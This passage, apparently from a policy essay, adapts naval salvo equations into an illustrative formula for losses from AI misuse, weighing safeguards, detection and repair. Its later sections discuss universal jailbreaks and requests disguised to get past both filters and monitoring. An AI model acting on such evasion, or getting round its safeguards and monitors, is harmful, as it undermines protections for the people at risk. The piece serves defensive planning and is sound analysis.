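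The same applies to deaths in a biological attack. Resilience does include measures taken in advance, as its supporters can fairly point out, but that is no reason to expect repair to make up for weaker safeguards.

### Hughes's salvo equation

A little arithmetic helps to show how much one layer of defence depends on the others. Naval officers had equations for gun battles as early as 1902, but those describe ships wearing each other down gradually. Missiles arrive almost together, so Hughes used a different equation for the losses from a single salvo:

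ships lost = (missiles fired − missiles stopped) ÷ hits each ship can take

"Missiles fired" counts only those aimed well enough to hit if nothing stops them. "Lost" means unable to fight, since Hughes estimated that sinking a ship takes two to four times as many hits as disabling it. The last term is staying power. He assumed that the defenders stop every missile until they reach their limit, and that all the rest hit.

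Suppose three ships come under attack and each can stop four missiles, so together they stop 12. If the enemy fires 16, four get through. If it takes two hits to put a ship out of action, the group loses two ships.

| Missiles fired | Missiles that get through | Ships lost if each can take 2 hits | Ships lost if each can take 4 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
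| 24 | 12 | All 3 | All 3 |
| 32 | 20 | All 3 | All 3 |

A loss of 1.5 ships means the group has lost half its fighting strength. With ordinary ships, only six missiles separate an attack that does no damage from one that disables the whole group. Doubling the ships' staying power halves the losses from 16 or 18 missiles but makes no difference against 12 or 32.

Even at 32, tougher ships may be worth having. Twenty hits spread over three ships is about seven each. By Hughes's estimate, a ship that can take two hits before it stops fighting sinks after four to eight, while one that can take four sinks after eight to sixteen. The navy would lose the battle either way, but it could probably tow the tougher ships home and repair them.

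A fuller version of Hughes's equation illustrates his argument about mistakes. It multiplies the number of missiles stopped by a figure between zero and one for the crew's alertness. If all three crews are taken by surprise and stop nothing, six missiles disable the ordinary ships and 12 disable the tougher ones. If the navy had doubled each ship's missile defences instead of making the ships tougher, an alert group could stop 24 missiles, but six missiles would still disable a surprised one.

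Galvin, a US Navy lieutenant writing in 1991, pointed out that decoys and jamming, known as soft kill, do not fit the subtraction in Hughes's equation. A ship can shoot at only a limited number of missiles at once, but chaff may work about as well against 20 missiles as against two. Galvin therefore multiplied the losses by the share of missiles that soft kill fails to defeat. If decoys defeat 90 per cent of the 20 missiles that get through in the last row of the table, only two hit, and the navy loses one ordinary ship instead of three.

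The order of these defences affects what a navy should buy. More guns help against a small salvo, but against a very large one ships need a defence that works equally well however many missiles arrive.

Hughes's warning that such equations cannot predict a battle draws on work by a student, Beall, who tested simple equations against past naval battles. The equations reproduced the results well, but only when Beall used facts known only afterwards, such as which side was surprised and how many shots hit.

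### A formula for misuse

Since extra requests do not use up an automatic filter, it works more like Galvin's decoys than like guns. A formula for AI misuse can therefore multiply the layers together:

loss = attempts × share passing safeguards × share not stopped by detection × harm × share not repaired

"Harm" is the average damage from one successful attempt. Detection counts only if it stops the attempt before it does damage. If a provider finds out later and warns the victim, the benefit counts toward the share repaired.

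The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people try to misuse a hosted model 10,000 times in a year. The safeguards let 1 per cent of these attempts through, which is 100. Detection stops half of those, and the remaining 50 each do $100,000 of damage, for a total of $5 million. The victims cannot repair 60 per cent of that damage, which leaves a loss of $3 million.

Halving any one of the five factors halves the loss to $1.5 million, so a sensible planner would look for the factor that costs least to halve.

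| Conditions | Loss |
|---|---|
| All layers working as above | $3 million |
| Nothing can be repaired | $5 million |
| Safeguards fail, detection still works | $300 million |
| Safeguards and provider detection both fail | $600 million |

The last row resembles an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. The loss is 200 times as large, and only measures outside the model can reduce it. To get back to $3 million by repair alone, victims would have to repair 99.7 per cent of the damage. Halving the number of attempts, cutting the damage from each to $10,000 and repairing 94 per cent of it would together achieve the same result. Stronger deterrents, better-protected computers and good backups might achieve much of this, though each of the three improvements is ambitious.

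The second row looks mild because the victims were already repairing only 40 per cent of the damage. Suppose instead that ten groups a year each try to make a weapon that would do $10 billion of irreparable damage. With the same safeguards and detection, the average loss is 10 × 1% × 50% × $10 billion, or $500 million a year. In about 95 years out of 100 there is no damage, and in most of the others the damage is $10 billion. Because repair is impossible, only detection and prevention, including prevention outside the model, can reduce the loss.

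The formula also treats its factors as independent, although they affect one another. If people who meet a refusal try again, a stricter filter will increase the number of attempts, and halving the share that passes may not halve the loss. If the provider closes their accounts, the number of attempts falls. Publicity about a successful attack may encourage imitators. A developer would have to measure these effects before using the formula for real decisions, and no one has good figures for several of the terms, especially the number of attempts that detection misses.

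### Why a universal jailbreak changes the calculation

The $3 million figure is an average, with about 50 attempts a year getting past both safeguards and detection. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, that number would be between 36 and 64 in most years, and the annual loss would usually fall between about $2.2 million and $3.8 million. Insurers and emergency planners could prepare for losses in that range.

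A universal jailbreak makes the attempts succeed or fail together. Armstrong (2011), in *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model*, examined the same problem with missiles. An attacker might aim a whole salvo in the wrong direction, or a ship's decoys might confuse all the missiles at once. His example was two missiles that each have a 50 per cent chance of hitting.

| Link between the two missiles | No hits | One hit | Two hits |
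|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Partly linked (correlation of 0.4) | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Completely linked | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The average is one hit in every row, but extreme results become more likely as the link gets stronger. Armstrong also compared a simple version of Hughes's model, with chance added, against simulated battles in 486 scenarios. The model did well when the missiles were independent, but when they were linked it underestimated how much the results would vary.

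Suppose an AI developer's safeguards stop every attempt at misuse in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year, someone publishes a universal jailbreak and all 10,000 attempts get through. On average, 1 per cent of attempts still get through and the loss is still $3 million a year, but the loss is zero in almost every year and $300 million in the bad one. The developer could go decades without an incident and conclude that its safeguards were nearly perfect.

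This makes quick detection more valuable. Thousands of people using the same trick leave a recognisable pattern. If the provider noticed it and blocked the trick after the first thousand attempts, the loss in the bad year would fall from $300 million to $30 million.

The result is worse if the jailbreak also defeats detection, for example if an attacker disguises requests so well that neither the filter nor the monitoring software detects them. The loss in the bad year would then be $600 million, and the average would rise from $3 million to $6 million a year. Layers failing together therefore raises the average loss, whereas links between attempts change only the spread of results.

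The formula can still give the right average if "share not stopped by detection" refers only to attempts that got past the safeguards. Measuring detection on ordinary attempts would be misleading, because the attempts that get past a filter may be the hardest to detect. A developer can check this by testing its monitoring on successful jailbreaks.

Repair may fail in the bad year too. In an ordinary year, victims and specialists repair 20 of 50 incidents. If the jailbreak causes 5,000 incidents and the available specialists can repair only 200, the other 4,800 cost $480 million, rather than the $300 million the formula gives. Recovery then resembles the guns in Hughes's equation, which can stop only a fixed number of missiles. A government that planned for recovery using an average year would train far too few people.

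### When moving money pays

Suppose a developer moves money from its filter to repair, and the share of attempts that get through rises from 1 to 2 per cent. The extra spending on repair would have to cut the unrepaired share from 60 per cent to below 30 per cent to reduce overall harm. If the share getting through rose only to 1.1 per cent, an unrepaired share below about 54.5 per cent would be enough. The shift makes sense only if the money was achieving little in the filter and can achieve more in repair.

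Small changes in a strong filter can have large effects. Raising the share it stops from 99 to 99.5 per cent saves $1.5 million, while the same half-point improvement in repair, from 40 to 40.5 per cent, saves $25,000. But that extra half-point of filtering may be much harder to achieve and may annoy many more legitimate users.

The case for spending on resilience is strongest when attackers can choose between models. Suppose half of the 10,000 attempts now use an open-weight model with no working safeguards or monitoring, and the other half still use the hosted one.

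| Change | Effect on the total loss of $301.5 million |
|---|---|
| Make the hosted model's filter perfect | Saves $1.5 million |
| Halve the share of damage that victims cannot repair | Saves about $151 million |
| Switch off the hosted model's filter but keep detection | Adds $148.5 million |

Improving the filter further would prevent almost no additional loss, because nearly all the damage comes through the open-weight model. But switching the filter off would increase the total loss by about half. The filter is therefore still preventing a great deal of harm, though someone who looked only at the first row might think it useless.

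The last row assumes that people give up when the hosted model refuses them. If they all switched to the open-weight model and it served them equally well, the filter would prevent nothing. Some would switch and others would lack the skill or patience, so the true value lies between these two cases. A developer could learn more by paying testers to attempt harmless substitute tasks after a refusal and recording how many succeeded with another model.

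Until someone has done this, it makes sense in the example for a government with new money to spend it on repair and for the developer to keep its filter.
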